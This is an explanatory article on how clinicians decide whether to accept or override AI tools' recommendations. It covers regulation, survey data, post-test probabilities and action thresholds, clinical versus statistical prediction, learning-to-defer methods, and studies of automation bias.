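# Clinician judgement and AI recommendations: when to rely on a tool and when to override it

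## What does a clinician decide when an AI tool makes a recommendation?

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate and answer medical questions. An AI recommendation is any output of such a tool that bears on a clinical decision, such as a box drawn on an image, a percentage or a paragraph of advice. In most current uses, a doctor or nurse then has to decide what to do about it. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that 99% of doctors in a recent Sermo survey said physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. It also describes a JAMA article in which Vinod Khosla, Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that keeping a human in the loop may make care worse.

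A clinician decides whether to accept the recommendation or override it, and either choice can harm the patient. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, argues that clinician review cannot serve as a failsafe for AI. It opens with the case of an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to write a note, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, overriding it leaves the patient's cancer untreated for longer, and the clinician may be liable for the delay.

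A clinician who disagrees with an AI tool has to give reasons, while one who agrees presumably has little to explain. Nurses seem to face similar extra paperwork. In an August 2026 Black Book Research poll of 202 nurses, 57% said they had to produce extra documentation to explain exceptions, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*.

The endocrinologist could also repeat the scan or ask a colleague before accepting or overriding the flag. Clinicians interviewed for Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, a report for the English health service, said that clinicians commonly do this when unsure. But waiting for a second opinion is itself a decision not to biopsy today, and the endocrinologist will still have to decide what to do about the flag afterwards.

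The same interviewees wanted clinicians to treat AI output as an uncertain estimate, as they would an outside opinion. Clinicians were used to doing this with laboratory tests, whose error rates stay fairly constant across broad groups of patients or vary with known factors. An AI tool's error rate is harder to judge because it may depend on features of the data that nobody has identified, and the tool's accuracy can drop sharply for patients unlike those in the training data. So a clinician can know that a tool performs well on average and still not know how much to trust it for a particular patient.

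### What the clinician can check

How much of a recommendation a clinician can verify depends on the kind of tool. The thyroid software is an image reader, a tool that marks or grades what it finds in a scan, photograph or slide. The clinician has the same image and, with the right training, can examine the marked spot and form a separate opinion. But the endocrinologist usually cannot see why the software graded the spot as it did, and cannot discuss the grade with it as they could with a radiologist.

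Software calculates a risk score by combining age, blood results, vital signs and diagnoses from the patient's record into a probability, for instance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician can check these inputs, and a mistyped potassium level is a good reason to discount the score. But when the score predicts a future event, the clinician has no way to check the prediction itself at the time. One patient's outcome won't show whether the score was right either, because even if a score of 30% is accurate, seven in ten of the patients who receive it will stay well.

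Large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that answer in prose. They seem to give the clinician the most to check, because their answers contain reasons, drug names, doses and often references, which the clinician can compare with a guideline or the patient's chart. But checking takes time, often the time the clinician hoped to save. The reasons also come from the same system as the conclusion, so a fluent justification is weak evidence that the conclusion is right.

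The categories also overlap in practice. Mayo Clinic Platform, the health system's business arm, has launched a chatbot that covers more than 35 specialties. It can draw on the patient's electronic record and gives access to 22 clinical calculators, according to TechTarget's *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*. A doctor using it may well receive a risk score during a chat.

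Whether US law treats decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on what a clinician can check. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision without directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for the recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

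Image readers fail the first condition, so they are devices, and they make up most of the FDA's list. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) reports 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorisations from 2023 to 2025.

The FDA applies its device rules to some risk scores and not others. Software that searches the record for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is a device, partly because a clinician in an emergency has no time to review its basis. So is software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for less urgent scores that estimate the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Lawyers at McDermott Will & Schulte,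 in *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), read the January revision of the guidance as a move towards lighter regulation. Practice may be looser than the guidance. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe risk scores in emergency departments as often locally developed and unregulated, although many scores for emergency use would seem to qualify as devices.

The LLMs that doctors consult are often general-purpose products that no device regulator has reviewed, according to the BMJ paper. The FDA has yet to settle its approach to generative AI. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper, and Lenz (2026) stresses in *Regulating a Moving Target* that this is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper contains 26 questions for the public and a tentative scheme that would rank products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA has cleared at least one product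 that contains an LLM, UpDoc's diabetes app for patients, but on narrow terms. The LLM handles only the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

### Whether to ask and whether to act

"Using AI" can refer to the decision whether to consult a tool or the decision whether to act on its output. Overriding a tool means seeing its recommendation and deciding against it, so a doctor who never opens the chatbot has not overridden it.

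With an LLM, the clinician usually decides both whether to consult it and what to do with its answer. With risk alerts and many image readers, the hospital has in effect made the first decision for everyone by installing the software, so the output appears whether or not the clinician wants it.

The decision to consult a tool depends on how it performs over many similar patients, what the clinician would do without it, and how much time it takes, while the decision to act on its output depends much more on the individual patient. The order of these decisions matters because a clinician cannot unsee a flag. An endocrinologist who would have sent a patient home with a benign diagnosis must now decide how to respond to the tool's warning. If no output would change the plan, there seems to be little reason to consult the tool.

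### Right and wrong advice, followed or not

Once the recommendation is on the screen, four results are possible. The table shows them for the thyroid flag.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** (the nodule is cancer) | Correct acceptance: the biopsy finds the cancer | Under-reliance: diagnosis and treatment come late |
| **Advice is wrong** (the nodule is a cyst) | Over-reliance: the patient has a needless biopsy | Correct override: the patient avoids the biopsy |

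Reliance here means acting on a recommendation. It is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. This may happen to nurses fairly often. Only 38% of nurses in the Black Book poll felt safe overriding AI, and those who did not may well follow an alert even when they doubt it.

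Appropriate reliance includes both of the correct cells, but the clinician must also get there by telling right advice from wrong. People who follow every suggestion of an accurate system will do well, but as Raees and Papangelis point out, they are merely complying. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and each case has only two options. A clinician who accepts every recommendation is right 90 times and over-relies ten times. A clinician who overrides ten at random will, on average, reject nine good recommendations and one bad one, and so be right only 82 times. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding improves the results only when more than half of the rejected recommendations are wrong. In the thyroid case, a needless biopsy and a late cancer diagnosis are not equally bad.

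Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happened, not why. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, is one possible cause of over-reliance. An endocrinologist could also study the nodule carefully, misread it and wrongly agree with the tool. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no prompt appeared. Omissions are easy to overlook in a table like the one above. A radiologist who doesn't look twice because the software left a real tumour unmarked has treated the missing flag as advice. The FDA expects automation bias to increase when users have to act urgently. Reliability can have a similar effect, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), because clinicians who rarely see a tool err may become less vigilant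 and miss its few errors.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Raees and Papangelis link this kind of refusal to people's confidence in their own ability and to a belief that the system's advice is inferior. That belief may be correct, in which case ignoring the advice is good judgement.

When deciding, the clinician does not know which row of the table applies. A biopsy will usually reveal it, but a decision against biopsy may leave the question open for years. The clinician may have the tool's record on earlier patients, commonly expressed as two figures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags, so a tool with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of every 100 cancers and misses ten. Specificity is the share of well patients whom it does not flag, so a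 tool with 80% specificity wrongly flags 20 of every 100 benign nodules. For a given tool, raising one figure usually lowers the other. If the developer lowers the score at which a flag appears, the tool will catch more cancers but also flag more cysts.

The endocrinologist most wants to know how likely cancer is now that the flag has appeared. Neither figure gives this, because it also depends on how common cancer is among the patients who get scanned. It is easy to confuse this probability with either figure. Health Education England, for example, gives the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, a "75 per cent false positive rate". This is best read as meaning that about three in four men with a raised result turn out not to have cancer, rather than that the test raises a false alarm in three out of four healthy men, which would be a specificity of only 25%.

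### How many clinicians face these decisions

The best-known figure for AI use among US physicians, 81%, is probably too high. The American Medical Association (2026), or AMA, announced in March that this share use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. In the full report, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question named at least one use of AI. The 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI uses their practice offers, whom the AMA counts under "awareness or use". The 2023 survey did not offer that answer, so it is fairer to compare 72% with 38%. That is still close to double, although the AMA has since added to its list of uses and all the figures are self-reported.

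Only 17% of doctors use AI for diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The most common use is summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% two years earlier. The next most common are discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), billing codes and visit notes (28%), and chart summaries (28%). The 17% figure probably understates how many doctors receive AI recommendations. A doctor who asks for the standard of care for a patient's condition and gets back the name of a drug has received a recommendation, even if the survey doesn't classify this use as diagnosis.

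The closest comparison for nurses is Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future 2026*, in which 41% of nurses and 57% of doctors said they use AI for work. Among those users, 30% of nurses and 37% of doctors frequently or always use a tool made specifically for clinical work. TechTarget reported that the sample was 692 nurses and 2,065 physicians in 118 countries, so it is not directly comparable with the AMA's.

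Frequent AI use has grown fast among nurses and faster among doctors. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, another publisher's survey, found that the share of nurses using AI several times a day rose from 16% in 2025 to 32% in 2026, and the share of doctors from 10% to 38%. *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) also gives 32% for nurses and lists patient education, communication and administrative tasks as the main uses.

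Polls otherwise disagree widely about how many nurses use AI. In a June 2026 survey of 465 registered nurses, 32% had never used AI-powered tools at work, according to Boston 25 News' *Nearly 60% of nurses say they aren’t fully prepared for the technology*. In the Black Book poll two months later, 77% used AI within electronic records and decision support, and 66% used predictive risk alerts. Small samples may explain some of the difference. The wording of the questions probably matters too. A nurse who answers a sepsis alert several times a shift may not think of that as using AI, because they never chose to consult it.

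## What would a sound rule for following or overriding require?

In Toro-Tobon and colleagues' thyroid case, the endocrinologist deciding whether to biopsy has to compare the chance of cancer after the tool's flag with the threshold above which a biopsy would do more good than harm. The tool's sensitivity and specificity help estimate the chance of cancer but not the threshold.

### From the flag to a probability

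The numbers for the thyroid case below are hypothetical. Before seeing the flag, the endocrinologist puts the chance of cancer at 3%, so of 1,000 nodules that look like this one, 30 would be cancer. The tool has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, so it flags 27 of the 30 cancers and 194 of the 970 benign nodules. About 12% of the flagged nodules (27 of 221) are therefore cancer. The flag has quadrupled the estimate, but the nodule is still probably a cyst.

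Doctors learn a shorter version of this calculation, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) sets out in terms of odds. The odds of cancer are the chance that the patient has it divided by the chance that they don't. The clinician multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the result appears in ill patients than in well ones. A flag appears in 90% of cancers and 20% of benign nodules, so its likelihood ratio is 4.5. The odds rise from 30/970, or 0.031, to 0.139, which is again a probability of about 12%.

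Skipping the starting estimate leads people, including physicians, to mistake a test's sensitivity for the chance of disease after a positive result. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the standard example of a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it.

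The starting estimate can also be wrong, and the updated estimate depends heavily on it. If the endocrinologist had started at 2%, the same flag would have raised the estimate to only about 8%. Nixon and colleagues cite a study in which 553 medical practitioners judged four clinical scenarios and widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after a test. An endocrinologist who did the same would order too many biopsies even if they updated perfectly on the flag.

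### How likely is likely enough?

The action threshold is the probability of disease above which acting does more good than harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme examples. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

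Almost 50 years ago, Pauker and Kassirer worked out how to calculate the threshold. Suppose a biopsy that finds a cancer does nine times as much good as a needless biopsy does harm. If p is the probability of cancer, a biopsy is worthwhile when 9p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 10%. In general, if the good is r times the harm, the threshold is 1/(r + 1).

The endocrinologist should therefore biopsy at a 12% chance of cancer. Biopsying all 221 flagged nodules would also do more good than harm overall. It would find 27 cancers, worth 27 × 9 = 243 units of good, while the needless biopsies would cause 194 units of harm.

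The nine is hard to settle on because a missed cancer, a sore neck, a week of worry and the cost of a pathologist's time have no common unit. Nixon and colleagues think this is the main reason the method never caught on outside teaching. They suggest working backwards from the probability by calculating (1 − p)/p, the ratio of harms at which acting and waiting are equally good. At 12% it is about 7, so the endocrinologist only has to judge whether missing a cancer would be at least seven times as bad as a needless biopsy. Their example is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine and no symptoms, who has a 6% chance of developing an infection with symptoms. Antibiotics now would make sense only if undertreating were at least about 16 times as bad as overtreating. They doubt that it is, and recommend watchful waiting.

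The ratio may also depend on the patient. *The threshold model revisited* treats the decision-maker as either the physician or the patient, and a patient who dreads surgery could reasonably choose a lower ratio than one who dreads cancer. One general reason to keep the ratio modest for thyroid nodules is that many thyroid cancers grow so slowly that finding them early does little good. ENT and Audiology News describes avoiding overdiagnosis and overtreatment as a priority in this field. The developer's cutoff score for raising a flag may not fit a particular patient's ratio.

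### When the tool and the clinician share their mistakes

The 12% depends on the assumption, probably false, that the tool is as good at catching cancers that look benign to the endocrinologist as it is at catching cancers in general. The endocrinologist and the software use the same ultrasound image, so both may well miss a cancer that has smooth edges and seems full of fluid.

Suppose that among nodules that look benign to this endocrinologist, the tool's sensitivity is only 60%, but its specificity is still 80%. It now flags 18 of the 30 cancers and the same 194 benign nodules. The likelihood ratio falls to 3, and the probability of cancer after a flag is 18 out of 212, or about 8.5%. That is below the 10% threshold, so declining the biopsy is right.

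The overlap could also make the tool's flag more informative. If cysts that look obviously benign to the doctor are also easy for the software, its specificity in this group might be 90%. Then the tool flags only 97 benign nodules, the probability rises to about 16%, and the endocrinologist should biopsy after all. The manufacturer's overall figures don't show which of these is true. Health Education England points out that a tool may or may not fail on the same cases that people find difficult.

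Radiologists seem to ignore the overlap. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without the output of an AI tool that used the same images. They fitted several models of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the tool's output as if it were independent of their own reading and gave it too little weight, 0.26 on a scale where 1 is correct, against 0.88 for their own view. If the endocrinologist weighed evidence this way, a 3% estimate and a likelihood ratio of 4.5 would lead to about 6.5%, and they would decline the biopsy whether the true figure was 8.5% or 12%.

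Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a person whose only mistake is to underweight the tool still gains from it, though less than they could. Someone who ignores the overlap between the tool's evidence and their own can end up worse off than with no tool, because they count the same evidence twice or even revise their estimate in the wrong direction. In the experiment, AI output made the radiologists' estimates worse when the tool's prediction was uncertain.

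An endocrinologist who declines the biopsy at 8.5% may still believe the tool works exactly as its makers describe. The flag has nearly tripled their estimate of the risk of cancer, but the estimate is still too low to justify a biopsy. Likewise, an endocrinologist who biopsies at 12% thinks the nodule is most likely benign.

So a sound decision will sometimes turn out badly. If the endocrinologist declines all 212 flags in the 8.5% example, 18 patients will have a cancer that a biopsy would have found. Anyone who reviewed only those 18 charts would see a clinician ignoring correct warnings.

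### When overriding helps over many cases

At the bedside, most clinicians override a tool when something seems wrong, without calculating likelihood ratios. Whether this helps depends on how often they override the tool when it is wrong and how often they override it when it is right.

Take a long run of yes-or-no cases in which the tool is right a share a of the time. The clinician overrides a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. Because there are only two options, overriding a wrong answer produces a right one and overriding a right answer produces a wrong one. The clinician therefore corrects h × (1 − a) of all cases and spoils f × a of them. Accuracy after the overrides is

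a + h(1 − a) − fa

and this is higher than a only if

h/f > a/(1 − a).

A clinician who catches most of a tool's errors can still lower accuracy by overriding too many of its correct answers. Suppose the tool is right in 90% of cases and the clinician catches 60% of its errors. If the clinician also overrides 10% of its correct answers, then in every 100 cases they fix six and spoil nine, and accuracy falls to 87%. If they override only 5% of its correct answers, they still fix six but spoil an average of 4.5, and accuracy rises to 91.5%.

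| Tool's accuracy | h/f must exceed | Most right answers a clinician can override if they catch 60% of errors | The same if they catch every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% | 11% |
| 98% | 49 | 1.2% | 2% |

The requirement gets stricter as tools improve. If a tool is right 98% of the time, even a clinician who corrects all of its errors will lower overall accuracy by overriding more than about one in 50 of its right answers. Overrides that helped when the tool was new could therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if the clinician's judgement hasn't changed. The relevant figure is the tool's accuracy on the clinician's own patients, which may differ from the published one.

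The thyroid calculation also applies here, with the tool's error in place of the patient's disease. The clinician's sense that something is wrong works like a diagnostic test for the tool's errors, with sensitivity h, false alarm rate f and likelihood ratio h/f. When errors are rare, a positive result is worth acting on only if h/f is high. Researchers can measure both rates by showing clinicians advice already known to be right or wrong.

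The formula counts all errors equally, which would be a mistake in the thyroid case. Of the 221 flagged nodules in the 12% example, 194 are benign, so an endocrinologist would make fewer errors by declining every flag than by following every flag. But the 27 missed cancers, at nine units each, would do more harm than the 194 avoided biopsies would do good.

To allow for this, one has to treat flags and all-clears separately. For flags, let h be the share of wrong flags that the clinician overrides and f the share of right ones. Declining a flag risks a missed cancer, so each right flag counts nine times, and h/f must exceed 9 × 27/194, or about 1.25, for overriding to be worthwhile. A reason for declining therefore needs to be only modestly more common in benign nodules than in cancers. Overriding an all-clear needs a much stronger reason, because the tool leaves 779 of the 1,000 nodules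 unflagged and only three of them are cancer. Even with a missed cancer counting nine times, the endocrinologist's reason for a biopsy would have to be about 29 times as common in the missed cancers as in the benign nodules.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl studied a very similar problem in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared professionals who weighed the facts of a case in their heads with formulas that combined the facts mechanically. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, stress that the comparison is between ways of combining data, whatever its source, so a doctor's impression of a biopsy slide can be an input to a formula. In one study they describe, pathologists rated slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then an untreatable cancer, on nine features and gave an overall rating of severity.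 The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, while a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings predicted survival modestly better.

Of 136 studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas, no more than 5% favoured the clinician, according to Meehl's 1996 preface (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, objects that these studies examined single, discrete decisions in the laboratory, unlike real clinical work, and that attempts to bring such formulas into practice have mostly failed. This is a fair objection to replacing clinicians with formulas, but it is weaker against using the evidence here, because deciding whether to accept one flag on one nodule is a fairly discrete decision.

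Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would still rely on the formula, because the broken leg is decisive and the formula doesn't include it. Broken legs are left out because they are too rare to matter in most predictions.

A broken leg has a very large h/f because it hardly ever turns up when the formula is right. The thyroid equivalent might be that a colleague biopsied the same nodule two months ago and found it benign, while the software had only the new image. A clinician's impression that the nodule looks benign is a much weaker reason to override, because the software analysed the same image.

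Unlike a broken leg, many useful facts should change a clinician's estimate without making the tool's output irrelevant. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, pneumonia is the likely explanation, and without one cancer becomes more likely. A tool that reads only the image lacks this information. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, giving radiologists the patient's history improved their readings on average.

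But people see too many "broken leg" exceptions. Dawes and colleagues describe experiments in which people who were given a formula's output and allowed to improve on it did worse than the formula alone. In one, experts received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using a personality test, and their judgements were less valid than the rule. The rule was right only about 70% of the time, so there were plenty of errors to find, and h/f needed only to exceed about 2.3 for overriding to help. In another, people guessed which baseball players had won an award, knowing that a simple rule picked the winner 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than the others, apparently because they used the rule less often, but both groups would have done better by always following it.

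Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tried this in only a few settings, but they offer an explanation. When researchers break expert judgements into parts, the part that a simple weighted sum of the facts can reproduce is related to the outcome. The rest is partly random inconsistency and partly a consistent element that might be called intuition, and neither predicts the outcome. If overrides come mostly from intuition about facts the formula already contains, they will spoil about the same share of the formula's right answers as they fix of its wrong ones.

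The exceptions in medicine fit this account. In one study, a doctor predicted the outcomes of intensive care patients better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiological measurements and chronic illness. The doctor had taken a history, examined the patients and looked at their X-rays, so probably knew things that were missing from the score. But this advantage may not last. APACHE-II's successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors did. As developers add more of the patient record to their tools, clinicians will presumably know fewer decisive facts that the tools lack.

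### Letting an algorithm choose who decides

If clinicians are poor at choosing when to override a tool, perhaps an algorithm could choose for them. Researchers call this learning to defer. The algorithm is trained on past cases that both the tool and clinicians assessed, to identify which kinds of case each handles better. It then assigns each new case to either the tool or a clinician.

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is an early medical example. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes it as an add-on to AI tools that read medical images and whose inner workings the hospital can't change. Its only input for a new patient is the tool's confidence score, from 0 for certainly healthy to 1 for certainly ill. CoDoC uses past cases to estimate how often the tool and the clinicians are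 right at each score, and a setting controls how much missed disease matters relative to false alarms. It accepts the tool's answer at scores where the tool does better and otherwise sends the image to clinicians, who read it without AI. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that, in practice, the tool decides at very high and very low scores and clinicians handle the middle.

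On old mammograms from the UK screening programme, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbitrator, while finding as many cancers and cutting clinicians' workload by 66%. It also reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of five commercial tools that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. For the other two, no rule for deferring to a clinician based on the tool's score could have made a significant difference. A tool's confidence helps in deciding when to defer only if it is related to whether the clinician would do better, and sometimes it isn't. All of these tests used historical data, so they didn't affect anyone's care.

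CoDoC also can't detect a "broken leg", a relevant fact about a patient that the tool's score leaves out. It sends two patients with the same score the same way, either to the tool or to a clinician, even if one had a benign biopsy last month. When a case goes to the tool alone, no clinician is there to notice the biopsy.

CoDoC's designers left out the most common arrangement in hospitals, in which a clinician sees the AI output. Agarwal and colleagues included it and found that the best policy rarely used it. Under that policy, most cases should go either to the tool alone or to a radiologist who cannot see its output, because the radiologists made mistakes when combining the AI output with their own judgement. If they had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have given many more cases to a radiologist with AI. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the cardiologist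 Eric Topol have also argued in an editorial for a clear separation of roles, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

Newer work suggests the opposite. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested an algorithm that chooses between the tool alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the tool's output. The test used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without the tool. When a single option was used for every case, accuracy was almost the same, at 91.9% for radiologists alone, 92.0% for the tool alone and 92.3% for radiologists with the tool. Choosing case by case raised accuracy to 97.5%, and the tool handled about 62% of cases by itself. When the algorithm could not choose a radiologist with the tool, it was no more accurate than the tool alone.

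The X-rays seem to come from the same project as Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which makes the disagreement puzzling. One difference is that Agarwal and colleagues allocated cases using only the tool's prediction, while Sun and colleagues' algorithm could also use which of 14 findings was in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It did as well with that information alone as with anything they added. An algorithm that uses only the finding amounts to a fixed list of who should read what. Such a list would be very convenient for a department if it held up, but 324 images is a small basis for it. Sun and colleagues also pooled the readings of several radiologists into one, because no single radiologist had read enough of the images. The list therefore suits an average reader and might not suit a particular radiologist.

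Getting the data is the main obstacle to all these methods. For each past patient, the algorithm's designers need the tool's output, the clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. Dvijotham and Cemgil write that a few hundred examples are typically enough. But when disease is rare, a hospital has to collect many more cases to include enough ill patients. CoDoC's designers trained its UK mammography version on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose between versions. Sun and colleagues found only one suitable public dataset that included readings made both with and without AI. For their two larger datasets, they had to simulate the AI and its effect on the radiologists.

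Clinicians also differ from one another and change over time. Researchers are working on both problems. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) concerns groups of experts with few recorded decisions, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns experts whose performance shifts.

A confirmed diagnosis may be the hardest item to get. Patients usually have a biopsy because someone already suspected disease, so medical records contain little evidence on whether patients who seemed well had the disease. Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average opinion of five specialists as their standard, so their results measure agreement with experts rather than diagnostic accuracy. The CoDoC researchers, by contrast, followed women in the UK for 39 months.

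A hospital would face the same difficulty in replacing the invented 60% in the thyroid example with a real figure. It would have to record what endocrinologists thought of each nodule before they saw the flag, and follow up the nodules that nobody biopsied, possibly for years.

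## How well do clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

To find out whether clinicians reject wrong advice much more often than right advice, researchers need cases with known answers and need to know what each clinician would have decided without the tool. They usually ask the clinician to record a first answer, look at the tool's advice, and then record a final answer. In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist would write "benign", see the flag, and then keep or change that answer.

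*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses these pairs of answers to define two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician switches to the tool's answer, out of those in which the clinician starts out wrong and the tool is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the clinician keeps the first answer, out of those in which the clinician starts out right and the tool is wrong. A perfect score is 100% on both. Both measures exclude cases in which the first answer and the advice agree, because a clinician who already thought the nodule was a cyst may not have relied on the tool.

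### Why agreement is a poor measure

Counting how often clinicians agree with the tool, or how often they change their minds after seeing its advice, is simpler but does not show whether they changed their minds in the right cases.

Suppose two doctors each judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases with a tool that is right in 80 of them. Each doctor's initial answers are right in 70 cases. The doctor is wrong and the tool is right in 20 cases, and the reverse is true in ten. The doctor and the tool agree in the other 70, but both are wrong in ten of those.

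| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (out of 20) | 10 | 5 |
| Switches to wrong advice (out of 10) | 2 | 7 |
| Final answers that match the tool's | 82 | 82 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 25% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 30% |
| Final answers that are right | 78 | 68 |

Each doctor changes their mind 12 times and agrees with the tool in 82 cases, but after the advice Doctor A ends up with eight more right answers and Doctor B with two fewer. Real data show a similar problem. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found agreement with AI as high as 81%, while appropriate reliance varied from study to study.

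Researchers also disagree about what to count as over-reliance. In Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 experiments, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and ten used an older one, which counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice, even if the person would have got the case wrong anyway. Doctor A over-relies in 12 of the 20 cases with wrong advice (60%) by the older definition, but in 2 out of 10 (20%) by the newer one. Comparing over-reliance rates between studies is therefore risky without checking the definition.

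Nobody should expect a clinician to score 100% on both measures, because some of a tool's errors follow no pattern a person could spot. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more realistic benchmark, which is the best performance someone could reach by combining their own prediction with the tool's.

A person who switches to the AI's advice at random 30% of the time will have a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 70%. The two scores add up to 100% at any random switching rate, so only a total above 100% is a sign that someone can tell right advice from wrong.

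In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, members of the public judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI tool. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% to mean that people were fairly good at recognising wrong advice. But the two figures add up to just over 100%, so people who switched at random would have done about as well.

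Clinicians may be better at telling right advice from wrong on medical cases than the public is on hotel reviews. Most of the research can't show whether they are, because 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people.

### When the advice is wrong

Doctors with training in AI still do worse when its advice contains errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. The trial gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each case. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the doctors and planted errors in three of the six for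 the other half.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the share of correct diagnoses in those cases fell by about 29 percentage points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors probably never saw the errors.

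But not all of the difference is over-reliance. A doctor who couldn't have diagnosed a particular case alone would get it right with good advice but wrong with bad advice, even if they saw that the advice was bad and rejected it. Some of the gap therefore comes from missing out on help. The trial can't show how much, because both groups had ChatGPT and there is no score for doctors working without it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested a way to reduce over-reliance.

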